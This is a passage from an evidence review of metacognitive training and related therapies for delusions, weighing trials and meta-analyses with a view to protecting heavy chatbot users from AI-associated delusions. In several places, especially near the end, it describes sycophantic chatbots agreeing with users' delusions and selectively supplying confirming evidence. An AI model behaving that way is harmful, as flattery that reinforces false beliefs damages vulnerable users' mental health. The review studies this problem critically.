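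In analyses limited to randomised trials, the effect on delusions was 0.23 or 0.38, and the effect on positive symptoms was 0.19. The best guess for the training's own effect on delusions therefore seems to be between 0.2 and 0.4. That would be useful for a cheap group programme, but it is well below 0.69.

The gains appear to last for some months at least. Penney and colleagues found that, in the randomised trials with a follow-up, trained patients and comparison patients both stayed roughly where they were at the end of treatment, so the difference between them lasted for up to a year. Measured from the start of treatment, the difference at follow-up was 0.39 for the outcomes that the training targets directly. Too few trials ran longer than a year for their results to be pooled. However, NeuRA's *Metacognitive training* (2020), a summary by an Australian research institute, rates Eichner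 and Berna's evidence that delusions stay reduced for up to six months as moderate to low in quality.

### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Much of the gap probably comes from studies without randomisation. Because the illness fluctuates and patients tend to join a study when they are doing badly, many will look better eight weeks later with or without the training. In a study with no comparison group, all of that improvement counts as an effect of the training. Penney and colleagues argue that it is arbitrary to exclude non-randomised studies that address the same question, and that they usually give similar estimates to randomised ones, but this is doubtful for a fluctuating illness.

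Even with a comparison group, patients who start the training may differ from those who don't. Naughton, Nulty and colleagues (2012) found 19 of 93 patients at a secure hospital in Dublin suitable for the training, as they report in *Effects of group metacognitive training (MCT) on mental capacity and functioning*. They compared the 11 who began it with eight who were still on the waiting list. Penney and colleagues included this study in their analysis. When they repeated the analysis with only randomised trials, the effects were in the same direction, but those on cognitive biases and daily functioning weakened to a trend.

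Weak comparison groups could also inflate the results. Meinhart and colleagues found that 57 per cent of the studies behind Penney and colleagues' estimate for delusions compared the training with usual care, and another 9 per cent had no comparison group. Patients on usual care don't get the weekly company, the trainer's attention or the expectation of improvement. However, neither Penney and colleagues nor Eichner and Berna found that the type of comparison made a significant difference to the results, though each subgroup had so few studies that they could have missed a moderate difference.

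Whether raters were masked made little difference to the results. A rater who knows which patients had the training may score their delusions more leniently, but when van Oosterhout and colleagues restricted their analysis to studies with masked raters, the effects were almost the same as in the full set after correction for publication bias (0.22 against 0.21 for positive symptoms, and 0.03 in both cases for delusions). The handling of dropouts made more difference. In studies that counted everyone assigned to each group, including those who left, the effect was 0.10 for positive symptoms and −0.02 for delusions. If patients who are not benefiting tend to leave, analyzing only those who remain makes a treatment look better than it is.

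Publication bias arises when researchers or journals are less likely to publish disappointing results. When Van Oosterhout and colleagues corrected for it, the effect on delusions fell from 0.22 to 0.03. Such corrections are unreliable with only seven studies, because they estimate the results of missing trials from the spread of the few that exist. In their larger set of studies, Penney and colleagues found no clear sign of publication bias for delusions, but they did find signs of it for hallucinations, cognitive biases, self-esteem, negative symptoms (such as withdrawal and lack of motivation) and quality of life. They consider real publication bias likely only for cognitive biases, because the other four were never a trial's main target. That reasoning isn't convincing, because disappointing secondary outcomes are the easiest to leave out of a paper.

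Both sides had a stake in the answer. Moritz, who co-developed the training, co-wrote Penney's meta-analysis and Meinhart's overview. For Penney's, he checked that the search was complete but took no part in selecting studies or in extracting or analysing data. Three of the six people who wrote van Oosterhout's meta-analysis had run the large Dutch trial that found no benefit. The developers responded to that meta-analysis with a letter, "Jumping to negative conclusions", in which they accused the Dutch team of bias in gathering studies. The Dutch team replied by asking whether quality or quantity should count. Liu's and Burlingame's estimates are useful because they come from papers that neither Moritz nor Woodward co-wrote. Liu's estimate for delusions (0.38) falls between the two sides' estimates, while Burlingame's for positive symptoms (0.19) is lower than both, though still statistically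 significant.

Penney and colleagues, however, attribute their larger effects mainly to newer, high-quality trials. They also found that weaker studies reported smaller effects on outcomes such as self-esteem and functioning, the opposite of what one would expect if poor methods were producing the benefit. The rise in effects since 2015 may therefore be partly real, perhaps because the developers revised the programme after the early setbacks.

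The effects also varied widely between studies. In Meinhart's recalculation of Penney's estimate for delusions, about 80 per cent of this variation reflects real differences rather than chance. The true effect in a new, similar study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.50, a moderate worsening, to 1.78, a very large improvement. In each of the meta-analyses of delusions, the largest study found no significant effect.

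Meinhart and colleagues rated two of the meta-analyses as low in quality and the others that they could rate as critically low. They classed all the significant results as "weak" evidence, partly because their scheme requires more than 1,000 treated patients for a higher rating. Few psychological treatments for psychosis would meet that requirement. The World Health Organization and the German psychiatric association nevertheless recommend the training, as Goncalves, Ochoa and colleagues (2026) note in *Baseline cognitive insight moderates the efficacy of metacognitive training for psychosis*.

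### Four trials

The Dutch trial, published in 2014, is the largest randomised trial in Penney's list. It assigned 75 patients with delusions to group training and 79 to usual care, and found no benefit. This is strong evidence against the highest estimate of the effect, 0.69, because a trial of this size would detect an effect that large more than nine times in ten, even after losing a quarter of its patients. The same trial would miss an effect of 0.3 more often than not, so its result is only weak evidence against a small benefit.

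In Germany, Moritz and his colleagues ran a trial of almost the same size. They gave 76 patients metacognitive training and 74 cognitive remediation, which uses exercises to improve abilities such as memory and attention. This is a harder test than a comparison with usual care, because both groups received a structured programme that could plausibly help. In 2013 the researchers reported that metacognitive training reduced delusional ideas. After three years, the patients given this training also had better self-esteem and quality of life than the comparison group, which the researchers called "sleeper" effects. Neither outcome had differed between the groups after four weeks or six months. A difference that appears only after three years on a secondary outcome could easily be chance, though the delay would also fit the idea that broader benefits come last. A later analysis of the same trial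 suggested that patients with low self-esteem, poor quality of life or social anxiety might benefit most.

A smaller trial from Hungary had a more favourable result. Fekete and colleagues (2022), in *Efficacy of metacognitive training on symptom severity, neurocognition and social cognition*, assigned 23 outpatients to 16 weekly sessions and 23 to usual care, with masked raters. According to *Cognitive Remediation as a Tool for Enhancing Treatment Dimensions of Schizophrenic Symptomatology*, a review that tabulates such trials, positive symptoms on a standard interview scale were 4.7 points lower in the trained group after treatment (p = 0.045) and 4.8 points lower six months later. Attendance was excellent, and patients described the training as useful and interesting. With 46 people and a p-value so close to the usual threshold of 0.05, one or two patients responding differently could have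 made the result non-significant. The trial also doesn't add independent support to Penney's estimate, which included the Hungarian data among its unpublished results.

Very small trials can also miss a real effect. Aghotor and colleagues (2010) compared 14 German patients who had the training with 12 who met to discuss newspaper articles. The effect size for positive symptoms was 0.43, which is larger than the likely true value but was not statistically significant. Counting the trials that found a significant effect is therefore a poor way to judge the training.

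Trials have not yet shown that the individual version, MCT+, reduces delusions more than the group version, though it ought to because it works directly on the patient's delusion. Liu and colleagues found a larger effect for MCT+, but they had only 11 studies and the advantage had disappeared by follow-up. In Penney's larger set of studies, individual and group training did not differ significantly.

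### Why delusions fall more than the biases

Metacognitive training is supposed to reduce delusions by reducing the biases that sustain them. In Penney's results, however, delusions fell by 0.69 and biases by only 0.16. Some gap is possible if different studies measured the two outcomes, but this one is hard to reconcile with the theory. Suppose the training affects delusions only through bias. In a simple linear model,

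fall in delusions = b × fall in bias

where both falls are in standard deviations and b is the strength of the link between the two. If bias is the only route, b cannot exceed 1, so a fall of 0.16 in bias could reduce delusions by 0.16 at most. With a more realistic b of 0.3, the reduction would be about 0.05. Using Liu's lower estimate of 0.38 for delusions doesn't close the gap. Nor does sampling error, unless the link is very strong. The upper end of Penney's interval for bias is 0.29, which with a b of 0.3 would still give only 0.09, below the lower end of Liu's interval.

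Penney and colleagues suggest that the bias tests, such as the beads task and the similar fish task, may be at fault. A noisy test shrinks the measured effect to √ρ times its true size, where ρ is the test's reliability on a scale from 0 to 1. For a true fall in bias of 0.38 to show up as 0.16, the reliability would have to be about 0.18, which is extremely low given that researchers usually want at least 0.7. It's more plausible that the tests measure something other than what the training changes. For example, someone may draw no more beads than before but be less sure of the conclusion.

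The newest analysis gives this idea some support. Goncalves and colleagues pooled the individual records of 614 patients from 13 studies, 355 of whom had the training. All had filled in the Beck Cognitive Insight Scale, which measures how willing people are to admit that they could be wrong (self-reflectiveness) and how sure they are of their judgements (self-certainty). Among the third of patients with the highest self-certainty at the start, self-certainty fell by 0.52 standard deviations more with training than without it. Among the lowest third, the difference was 0.03. Self-reflectiveness showed a similar pattern, with a gain of 0.51 in the third who started lowest and none in the others. Over a quarter of the patients already had good insight at the start, so averages across whole trials would have hidden some of the benefit.

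These results fit the developers' later view that the training works mainly by reducing overconfidence. But after eight weeks of learning that overconfidence is a problem, patients can tell which answers on such a questionnaire look better. Goncalves and colleagues also describe the differences as modest in absolute terms, and not every contributing study had its own control group. Most importantly, they did not test the central link in the theory, whether the patients whose certainty fell were the ones whose delusions improved. They leave that to future studies.

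The two largest trials give some evidence against the idea that the benefit of metacognitive training comes from company, attention and hope rather than from changes in reasoning. If it did, the training should do well against usual care and poorly against another programme that offers the same things. Instead, the Dutch trial found no benefit over usual care, and the German trial found a benefit over cognitive remediation. Two trials cannot settle the matter, and the teams may have delivered the training differently.

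It is also possible that reducing cognitive bias does not directly reduce symptoms. In a study that Penney and colleagues summarise, Schneider and colleagues (2018) assessed 176 German patients after individual modules. Cognitive bias fell most after the module on changing beliefs, but positive symptoms improved after the second module on working out what other people think. This could be because patients need time to apply a lesson to their own beliefs, and some of the changes may be chance because there was no comparison group. But if less bias led directly to fewer symptoms, one would expect the two to improve together at least some of the time.

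Goncalves and colleagues cite a 2026 meta-analysis by Massicotte and colleagues, which found that cognitive behavioural therapies designed to change reasoning biases in schizophrenia also have inconsistent and limited effects on those biases. An earlier review by Goncalves's group gave metacognitive training its strongest grade of recommendation for delusions but only a grade 4 for metacognition.

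The trials support a modest effect on delusions but don't establish how the training works. It may change people's confidence in a way the usual tasks don't detect. I think the evidence is too weak to conclude this firmly, but this explanation fits the results better than a large undetected change in jumping to conclusions.

### Harms

Few researchers have looked for harm systematically. Of the ten meta-analyses and re-analyses in Meinhart's overview, only one lists adverse effects among its outcomes. Penney and colleagues pooled results on hallucinations, self-esteem and quality of life, but not on adverse events.

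The clearest warning is that in Schneider's study, positive symptoms and cognitive biases both became more severe after the modules on mood and on self-esteem. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the modules caused this. Patients' symptoms vary from week to week anyway, and a study that examines many modules separately will find some increases by chance. But the modules could plausibly have caused the increases, because in them people think about sadness and failure, whereas most of the others use puzzles about strangers. Anyone adapting the training for chatbot users should not assume that the mood material is safe, and whoever delivers the training should check on participants afterwards.

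Penney and colleagues found that metacognitive training slightly improved self-esteem on average (0.17), though this result comes from only five reports and shows signs of publication bias. The average could also hide a minority who got worse. Patients whose delusions made them feel important would be most at risk, because losing a flattering belief could make them feel worse about themselves. None of the pooled results separates these patients from those with other kinds of delusion.

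NeuRA describes moderate-quality evidence that patients find metacognitive training more acceptable than the comparison treatments. This matters because people tend to stop attending programmes they dislike, but satisfaction doesn't show whether any patients deteriorated, so trials need to record that separately.

### Who took part

Across the studies that Penney and colleagues reviewed, the average age was 37, 63 per cent of participants were male, and 94 per cent had a diagnosis on the schizophrenia spectrum. The average duration of illness was 13 years in the 22 studies that reported it. In the 19 studies that reported medication, the average antipsychotic dose was equivalent to 563 milligrams of chlorpromazine, an older antipsychotic that researchers use to compare doses of different drugs.

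These trials therefore measured what the training adds to medication, and they cannot show what it would do for someone who has never seen a psychiatrist. Untreated delusions might respond less, because medication may already have loosened the beliefs of patients in the trials. But delusions that are only a few weeks old might respond more, because they have had less time to gather supporting memories and shape a person's life.

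People early in an illness are the closest match to the Vanderbilt patients, most of whom were in their first episode. Only four of the 43 studies in Penney's table are listed as first-episode studies, although many of the others do not give the stage of illness. The largest of the four, a Spanish trial, compared 65 patients who had the training with 57 who had psychoeducation, which teaches people about their illness. Illness duration did not significantly change the effect in Penney's analysis, which is mildly encouraging, but the analysis compared the averages of whole studies, an insensitive way to detect differences between patients.

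Of the 614 patients whose records Goncalves and colleagues pooled, only about 15 (2.5 per cent) had delusional disorder, in which delusions occur without most of the other symptoms of schizophrenia, and about 21 (3.4 per cent) had a brief psychotic disorder. Meinhart and colleagues excluded meta-analyses of patients whose psychosis was part of a mood disorder such as mania. This matters for chatbot users because grandiose beliefs, the most common kind in the support group's reports, are also typical of mania. A person in a manic episode needs treatment for the mania, and these trials provide no evidence that reasoning puzzles would help.

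The results may overstate the benefit for users who are not ill. Goncalves and colleagues found that insight improved mainly in patients who started with little of it, and they report a similar pattern for positive symptoms in a separate analysis still under review. People with mild, loosely held suspicions have less room to improve, so a trial in this group would need many more participants to detect a benefit.

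The patients had also agreed to treatment in a clinical setting, and staff at the Dublin hospital judged only about one patient in five suitable. Many heavy chatbot users with a growing false belief do not think anything is wrong, so they would have no reason to join a group for people with psychosis.

Finally, the trials tested the training as a treatment, whereas protecting chatbot users would mean preventing false beliefs from taking hold or growing stronger. Penney and colleagues finished their search in September 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. None of the patients in their analysis could have discussed a delusion with it between sessions, so the results don't show whether the training works while a chatbot is reinforcing the belief.

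## Other therapies that train reality testing, and results in people who are not patients

Trials of metacognitive training suggest that it modestly reduces delusions, but they don't show which part of the programme is responsible. Trials of other treatments, designed around particular suspected causes of delusions, offer better clues. Reality testing means checking a belief against outside evidence and alternative explanations. A patient can do this by thinking more slowly about a fear, as in a therapy called SlowMo, or by going somewhere frightening and seeing what happens, as in the Feeling Safe Programme. Both therapies grew out of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for psychosis, which uses both methods.

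### SlowMo: thinking more slowly about a fear

Philippa Garety and her colleagues in London developed SlowMo for paranoia, the fear that other people intend harm. Patients have eight individual sessions of 60 to 90 minutes within 12 weeks. *Bridging the Digital Divide in Psychological Therapies* describes how patients learn that fast thinking is part of human nature but can fuel worries. Their worries appear on a touchscreen laptop as large, fast-spinning bubbles. The therapist helps them slow down, for instance by considering how a bad mood or a past experience might affect the worry, or by looking for a safer explanation. A phone app stores the safer thoughts for use between sessions.

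Patients therefore work on their own fears rather than on the puzzles about strangers used in group metacognitive training. *SlowMo therapy, a new digital blended therapy for fear of harm* analysed what 140 patients entered. Ninety-three per cent recorded a worry about persecution, and 76 per cent recorded a specific safer alternative to a worry. General coping thoughts were more common (85 per cent), so some patients learned to calm themselves without finding another explanation for what they feared.

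*Effects of SlowMo, a Blended Digital Therapy Targeting Reasoning, on Paranoia* (Garety, Ward and colleagues, 2021) compared SlowMo plus usual care with usual care alone in 361 patients, with masked assessors. The main outcome was the total score on a paranoia questionnaire after 24 weeks, on a scale from 32 to 160. SlowMo patients scored 5.3 points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant (d = 0.20, p = 0.06), and the researchers had planned for a difference of ten points.

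Most other measures of paranoia favoured SlowMo. The same questionnaire showed a significant difference at 12 weeks (0.30), and assessors rated the delusions as less severe at 24 weeks (0.50). This consistency is some evidence for SlowMo, but the treated patients also spent more than eight hours on average with a psychologist, and the comparison group had no equivalent contact. Garety and colleagues point out that a shorter, earlier version did beat an active comparison treatment.

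More surprisingly, SlowMo barely affected jumping to conclusions, one of the two reasoning habits it was meant to change. Patients also did not become significantly more likely to offer an alternative explanation for their experiences. However, their estimate of the chance that they were mistaken about the delusion rose from 35 to 49 per cent over 12 weeks, compared with a rise from 35 to 40 per cent with usual care. This is similar to the later view of metacognitive training's developers that patients improve by becoming less certain.

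The trial provides little evidence of how much the app itself contributed. Garety and colleagues counted patients as adherent if they had used its home screen at least once after three or more sessions, and 71 per cent of the 140 patients they assessed met that undemanding standard. The Health Research Authority's *SloMo2* describes a follow-up study that is evaluating the therapy in routine care. According to the trial listing on Syfrah (2024), the study has a single group and no masking, and its main data are due in September 2027. It should show whether ordinary services can deliver the therapy, but without a comparison group it will be poor evidence of how much the therapy helps.

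### Feeling Safe: testing the fear in the real world

Daniel Freeman's group in Oxford regards a persecutory delusion as a mistaken belief about danger. In their model, worry, poor sleep, low self-confidence and hearing voices keep the belief going. So do safety behaviours, the precautions people take against the threat, because someone who always takes them never finds out that they were unnecessary.

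Patients choose from modules on these problems, and the therapist encourages everyone to finish with the one in which they enter situations they fear. The man who suspects his colleagues might have stopped eating in the canteen. He and his therapist would write down his prediction that people will fall silent when he walks in, and he would then go in and look up from his tray to see whether they do. A third of the sessions in the main trial took place outside the home or clinic for tests like this.

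That trial, *Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme)* (Freeman, Emsley and colleagues, 2021), assigned 130 patients to Feeling Safe or to befriending. All of them had held a persecutory delusion for at least three months with at least 60 per cent conviction. The same psychologists delivered both treatments, and in befriending they listened warmly and kept mostly to everyday topics. Befriending is a much harder comparison than usual care. Freeman and colleagues found two earlier trials of CBT against befriending, and in neither had CBT done better by the end of treatment.

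After six months, average conviction had fallen from 87 to 49 per cent with Feeling Safe and from 86 to 60 per cent with befriending. The adjusted difference was 10.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 19.8), just above the ten-point minimum the researchers had set in advance to justify developing the therapy further. Half of the Feeling Safe patients ended with less than 50 per cent conviction, compared with 35 per cent of the befriending patients, but this difference was not statistically significant. By 12 months the gap in average conviction had narrowed to 8.4 points and was no longer significant, although delusions were still less severe overall in the Feeling Safe group. Feeling Safe patients also had about 20 hours of therapy, compared with 15 for befriending patients, which could explain some of the advantage.

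Freeman and colleagues describe these as the largest treatment effects anyone has seen for persistent delusions, with d = 0.86 for conviction and 1.20 for severity. Those figures are hard to compare with the ones for metacognitive training. Both this trial and Garety's divided the difference between groups by the spread of scores at the start. They had admitted only patients with strong symptoms, so the starting scores were bunched together. In the Feeling Safe trial, the standard deviation of conviction was about 12 points at the start and 32 at the end. Meta-analyses usually divide by the spread at the end of treatment, which gives much smaller effects:

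| Trial and outcome | Comparison | Effect as published | Effect using the spread at that assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowMo, severity of delusions, 24 weeks | Usual care | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Feeling Safe, conviction, 6 months | Befriending | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| Feeling Safe, severity of delusions, 6 months | Befriending | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| Feeling Safe, severity of delusions, 12 months | Befriending | 0.87 | 0.36 |

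The last column is not neutral, because a therapy that helps some patients a great deal and others not at all will widen the spread. Still, Feeling Safe now appears to have a moderate advantage over befriending, which is impressive because other therapies have rarely achieved that.

Patients' conviction fell by 27 points with befriending, even though their therapists did not set out to challenge the delusion. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, but regular, friendly attention may help. A sycophantic chatbot also offers attention, but it will discuss the delusion for as long as the user likes and agree with it.

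Some patients may need the gentler approach. Jenner, Payne and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the trial in *Learning How to Improve the Treatment of Persecutory Delusions*. They found that about a quarter of the Feeling Safe patients, all with very high conviction, improved little or not at all, while similar patients did better with befriending. The comparison involved only 14 people in one group and 15 in the other, and the researchers had to estimate which befriended patients belonged in it, with an average probability of 0.56. They treat the finding as a hypothesis and suggest trying the two treatments in sequence.

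Freeman's group has since put the programme online. In *A 6-month supported online program for the treatment of persecutory delusions* (Freeman, Isham and colleagues, 2025), 14 patients worked through the modules with regular calls from a clinician. The severity of their delusions fell by 7.1 points, about as much as with face-to-face Feeling Safe (6.9) and more than with befriending (4.0). The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of this fall the programme caused. *Efficacy of a 6-month supported online programme (Feeling Safer)* describes a randomised trial with 484 patients, in which peer-support workers, graduate psychologists or CBT therapists will support patients using the programme. If peer-support workers do as well as therapists, treatment of this kind could reach far more people.

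### CBT for psychosis when the raters are masked

In standard CBT for psychosis, therapist and patient trace how an event led to an interpretation, weigh the evidence for that interpretation and consider alternatives. *Cognitive behavioural therapy for the treatment of schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (Berendsen, Berendse and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 26 meta-analyses of this therapy. The best-supported estimate of its effect size for delusions at the end of treatment was 0.36, from 27 randomised trials. At longer follow-up, the evidence was weak or the effect was not significant.

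In many of those trials, the assessors may have known who had received therapy. *Tailoring Cognitive Behavioral Therapy to Subtypes of Voice-Hearing* cites an influential meta-analysis by Jauhar and colleagues, which grouped trials by how well the assessors had been masked. CBT reduced positive symptoms by 0.57 in trials where masking had probably failed, but by only 0.08, which was not significant, where it had probably held. Other researchers have criticised how Jauhar and colleagues examined masking, and the figures cover hallucinations as well as delusions. But a gap that wide is a reason to distrust unmasked ratings, even though masking made little difference in van Oosterhout's analysis of metacognitive training.

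The measured benefit of CBT for delusions also depends on the comparison treatment. In a critical commentary, *Does Cognitive Behavior Therapy for psychosis (CBTp) show a sustainable effect*, Laws (2016) discusses an earlier meta-analysis by Stephanie Mehl's group. CBT reduced delusions more than usual care did, with an effect size of 0.27, but this almost halved after correction for probable missing studies. Compared with other active treatments, the effect was a non-significant 0.16, and it had disappeared by follow-up (−0.04, from only five trials). Talking through the evidence for a delusion may therefore, on its own, add rather little to the benefit of regular meetings with a therapist.

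### Slower reasoning, new experience, or less worry

Researchers usually use mediation analysis to find out how a therapy works. They estimate how much of its effect on delusions disappears once they account for its effect on something else, such as worry. In the SlowMo trial, participants' acceptance that they might be mistaken accounted for about 40 per cent of the effect on paranoia at 12 weeks and 56 per cent at 24 weeks. Worry accounted for about as much, although SlowMo does not target it directly. The two shares add up to more than 100 per cent at 24 weeks, so they must overlap.

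The same problem is more obvious in the Feeling Safe trial, where the shares for 12 possible mediators add up to about 408 per cent. These are the ones that bear on the question:

| Possible mediator | Share of the effect on conviction at 6 months |
|---|---|
| Feeling vulnerable | 97.7% |
| Possibility of being mistaken | 94.1% |
| Feeling safe around other people | 38.7% |
| Worry | 27.1% |
| Insomnia | 14.8% |
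| Safety behaviours | 11.2% |
| Jumping to conclusions | 0.6% |

The second figure is weaker support for training people to doubt than it appears, because it is close to circular. A patient who is 90 per cent sure that the neighbours are plotting is unlikely to put the chance of being mistaken at 60 per cent. The two questions measure nearly the same thing, and the researchers asked both at the same assessment, so a change in one answer can hardly explain a change in the other.

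Only one of the 64 Feeling Safe patients completed the module on reasoning, and the rest chose to work on other problems. Yet the therapy raised patients' scores for the possibility of being mistaken by 14 points more than befriending did. Jumping to conclusions improved slightly more with befriending. People can evidently become less certain of a delusion without lessons in reasoning. Later descriptions of the programme no longer list a reasoning module.

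The trial is good evidence for the package, but much weaker evidence for the obvious alternative explanation, that patients improved because of new experiences they had while testing their fears. Of the 64 patients, 56 completed the module in which they did this, but nearly all of them had other modules as well. Safety behaviours, which that module asks patients to drop, fell about as much with befriending. Patients also came to feel much less vulnerable, but not reliably safer.

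A cleaner experiment supports treating worry to reduce delusions. Freeman and colleagues gave six sessions on worry alone to some of 150 patients with persecutory delusions. According to their summary, worry and delusions both fell by about 0.5, the gains lasted six months, and the change in worry explained the change in delusions. The evidence for treating sleep is less convincing, because insomnia treatments have improved patients' sleep but had unclear effects on their delusions.

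A newer trial, *Efficacy of an emotion-oriented cognitive behavior therapy for delusions (CBTd-E)* (Mehl, Hautmann and colleagues, 2026), complicates this. It offered 47 patients 25 sessions on managing emotions, sleep and self-esteem, while another 47 waited. Worry fell by 0.52, about as much as in Freeman's trial, and sleep improved by 0.49. Delusions did not improve significantly on the masked ratings. The estimate favoured the therapy by 0.45, but the interval, −0.36 to 1.26, ranges from modest harm to a very large benefit. Only 49 of the 94 patients had masked ratings at six months. The patients' own questionnaire answers were more discouraging, with a difference of just 0.15.

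These trials give the least support to slower evidence gathering, at least as measured by the beads task. Becoming less certain of a delusion is almost by definition an improvement. Reducing worry probably helps some people whose delusions frighten them. The strongest single result came from a therapy that combines several components and lets patients choose among them, but no trial has yet tested those components separately.

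### Evidence closer to prevention

Everyone in those trials already had a delusion. The closest evidence on prevention comes from people at high risk of psychosis, who are mostly young, have sought help, and have psychotic symptoms too mild or brief for a diagnosis.

One such trial is unusually relevant because its therapists taught participants about cognitive biases. Van der Gaag and colleagues (2012), in the Netherlands, offered up to six months of CBT that presented odd experiences as common and explained how habits such as jumping to conclusions can turn them into delusions. Over 18 months, 10 people in the CBT group (about 11 per cent) developed psychosis, compared with 22 (about 22 per cent) of those who had only the usual treatment for their other problems. This amounts to one case prevented for every nine people treated. But the result was fragile, as the p-value rose from 0.03 to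 0.06 when the researchers put five people who should not have entered the trial back into the analysis.

A larger British trial had a different result. Morrison and colleagues (2012) assigned 288 people to cognitive therapy with monitoring or to monitoring alone. Twenty-three developed psychosis, far fewer than expected, and the rate did not differ significantly between the groups. Therapy made psychotic symptoms less severe but not less distressing.

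Reviews also disagree. *Evidence-based psychosocial interventions in schizophrenia* cites a recent meta-analysis in which CBT reduced both the mild symptoms and the number of people who went on to develop psychosis, at every time point. In 2018, Davies and colleagues compared all the preventive treatments in a single analysis and found no good evidence that any was better than the others. CBT probably helps somewhat, but the Dutch trial cannot show whether the lessons on bias were responsible, because participants also had months of reassurance and attention from a therapist.

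### Exercises without a therapist

Heavy chatbot users are more likely to accept an app than a course of therapy. The best-tested app for paranoia is STOP (Successful Treatment of Paranoia), which people use alone on their phones. In each weekly session of about 40 minutes, they read 40 short texts describing situations that invite a paranoid interpretation, such as a stranger staring at them. They then fill in missing words and answer questions that lead them to a harmless interpretation, such as that the stranger is curious. This method, called cognitive bias modification, gives people practice in reaching harmless interpretations, whereas metacognitive training teaches them to notice how they reach any interpretation.

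Before the app existed, its developers tested a single session on volunteers who were prone to paranoia but were not patients. They found preliminary evidence that the session changed how the volunteers interpreted ambiguous situations. This outcome is close to what the exercise trains, and it does not show that anyone became less convinced of a suspicion they already had. *Transdiagnostic App–Based Cognitive Bias Modification Intervention for Paranoia* also describes preliminary results from a laboratory version with 63 participants.

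Yiend (2025), in *Successful Treatment Of Paranoia Trial, 2024*, reports the full trial, in which 274 people used STOP for six weeks, used it for 12 weeks, or read neutral texts in the same app. Neither participants nor assessors knew who had which version. Paranoia fell more in the 12-week group than in the comparison group, with a more modest improvement after six weeks. The outcome was a questionnaire about participants' own lives, so the effect extended beyond the exercises. But Yiend gives no effect sizes, so the benefit could be large or too small to notice. The trial's entry in a public registry, ISRCTN's *STOP* (2021), listed no full results paper in January 2026.

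It is also unclear how many participants were not patients. Yiend describes recruitment from "clinical and non-clinical populations", but according to the registry, participants had to have had clinically significant symptoms for at least a month, and healthy volunteers were excluded. A rating of "mild" was enough to qualify, so the sample probably included people with less severe paranoia than in the SlowMo or Feeling Safe trials. A summary on ISRCTN lists 11 serious adverse events among the 182 people who used STOP and two among the 92 in the comparison group. The investigators judged that the app had caused none of them. With so few events, the imbalance could be due to chance, but a larger trial should watch for it.

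These results cannot replace a trial of unguided metacognitive training. Its app delivers the programme's exercises, but the trials that established the programme's reputation used a trainer, who explains the point of a puzzle, notices when somebody has misunderstood it and gives people a reason to come back. Freeman and colleagues note that people generally take up guided online programmes more than unguided ones. STOP kept 85 to 88 per cent of its participants, depending on the report, but researchers also contacted them for assessments every six weeks. An app that people download on their own would probably lose many more of its users.

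### Analytic thinking and conspiracy beliefs

Researchers studying conspiracy theories have tested reasoning exercises on people who are not ill. Swami and colleagues (2014) ran three small experiments. In one, 112 people did a word task designed to prompt analytic thinking. In the others, 189 students and 140 members of the public answered questions in a hard-to-read typeface, because the extra effort was expected to make them think more carefully. In all three experiments, belief in conspiracy theories was lower than in a comparison group.

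These results are a poor basis for further work. The manipulations lasted minutes, and the experiments did not test whether belief stayed lower in the following weeks. The theory behind the typeface also has weak support. Meyer and colleagues (2015) pooled 17 studies and found that hard-to-read type did not improve people's answers to reasoning problems. If it does not make people reason better, it is unclear why it would make them doubt a conspiracy theory.

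Longer teaching looks more promising. O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 studies with 7,179 participants and found that most attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs failed. The more successful ones encouraged analytic thinking or taught critical thinking, and the largest effect came from a three-month university course on telling science from pseudoscience. Such a course takes far more time than a warning or a puzzle, and the students who complete it have some interest in the subject.

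Here the training did reach beliefs about the real world, such as who was behind the London bombings of 2005. But most participants had little at stake. A person who thinks a government hid something about a bombing can change his mind in private, while someone who has told his family that he and a chatbot have overturned physics has much more to lose. Conspiracy believers also share their belief with a community, so the research provides little evidence about a belief that one person formed with a chatbot and nobody else shares. Factual conversations with an AI can also reduce conspiracy beliefs, but they work by supplying counter-evidence, not by training the person to reason.

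### What could carry over to a user without a diagnosis

In both SlowMo and Feeling Safe, patients became more willing to think they were wrong about a belief that mattered to them. This is the finding most likely to carry over to chatbot users, since most of them have far less entrenched beliefs than these patients. Patients in both therapies worked on their own fears with a therapist, so a course for chatbot users should bring in the user's own belief early. That would make it closer to the individual version of metacognitive training than to the group version.

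Testing a belief in the world could also help chatbot users, because the evidence comes from outside the chatbot. A user who thinks strangers are following him can predict what will happen if he goes for a walk without his usual precautions, then take the walk. But these therapies treat fear, and many of the reported AI-associated delusions are grandiose. SlowMo and Feeling Safe admitted only people with paranoia, and only two of the 94 patients in Mehl's trial had delusions of grandeur. When a frightening prediction fails, the patient feels relief. A user who believes he has discovered new physics would have to send his theory to a physicist and risk losing it, so he has good reason to delay or to explain away the reply. These trials offer almost no guidance on that problem.

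Help with worry and sleep seems worth offering to users who are frightened or who talk to a chatbot through the night. It is less likely to suit someone who is elated and may be manic.

The size of the benefits will not carry over to heavy chatbot users. In the Dutch prevention trial, 22 per cent of the comparison group developed psychosis, so halving the risk prevented one case for every nine people treated. If one in 1,000 heavy chatbot users developed a delusion in a given period, a figure chosen only for illustration, an equally effective programme would have to reach 2,000 users to prevent one case. Six months of therapy for each of them would not be feasible. A short exercise might still be worthwhile if it were cheap and harmless, but short exercises have the weakest evidence of changing beliefs people care about.

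## Why gathering more evidence can fail when the chatbot selects it

Metacognitive training teaches patients to wait for more evidence before making up their minds. This works in the exercises because the next picture does not depend on what the patient has guessed. Likewise, the order of the beads in the beads task does not depend on which jar the participant favours. A sycophantic chatbot is more like an experimenter who asks which colour the participant expects and then looks through the jar for a bead of that colour. Looking at more evidence can help someone who has seen too little, but it does not correct for selection while the same source keeps choosing what the person sees.

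### A rational user who still spirals

In a model by Chandra and colleagues (2026) at MIT and the University of Washington, even a perfectly rational user can end up in a delusional spiral (The Decoder, *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*). The researchers wanted to know whether a spiral requires poor reasoning, so they simulated a user who makes no errors in weighing what she reads.

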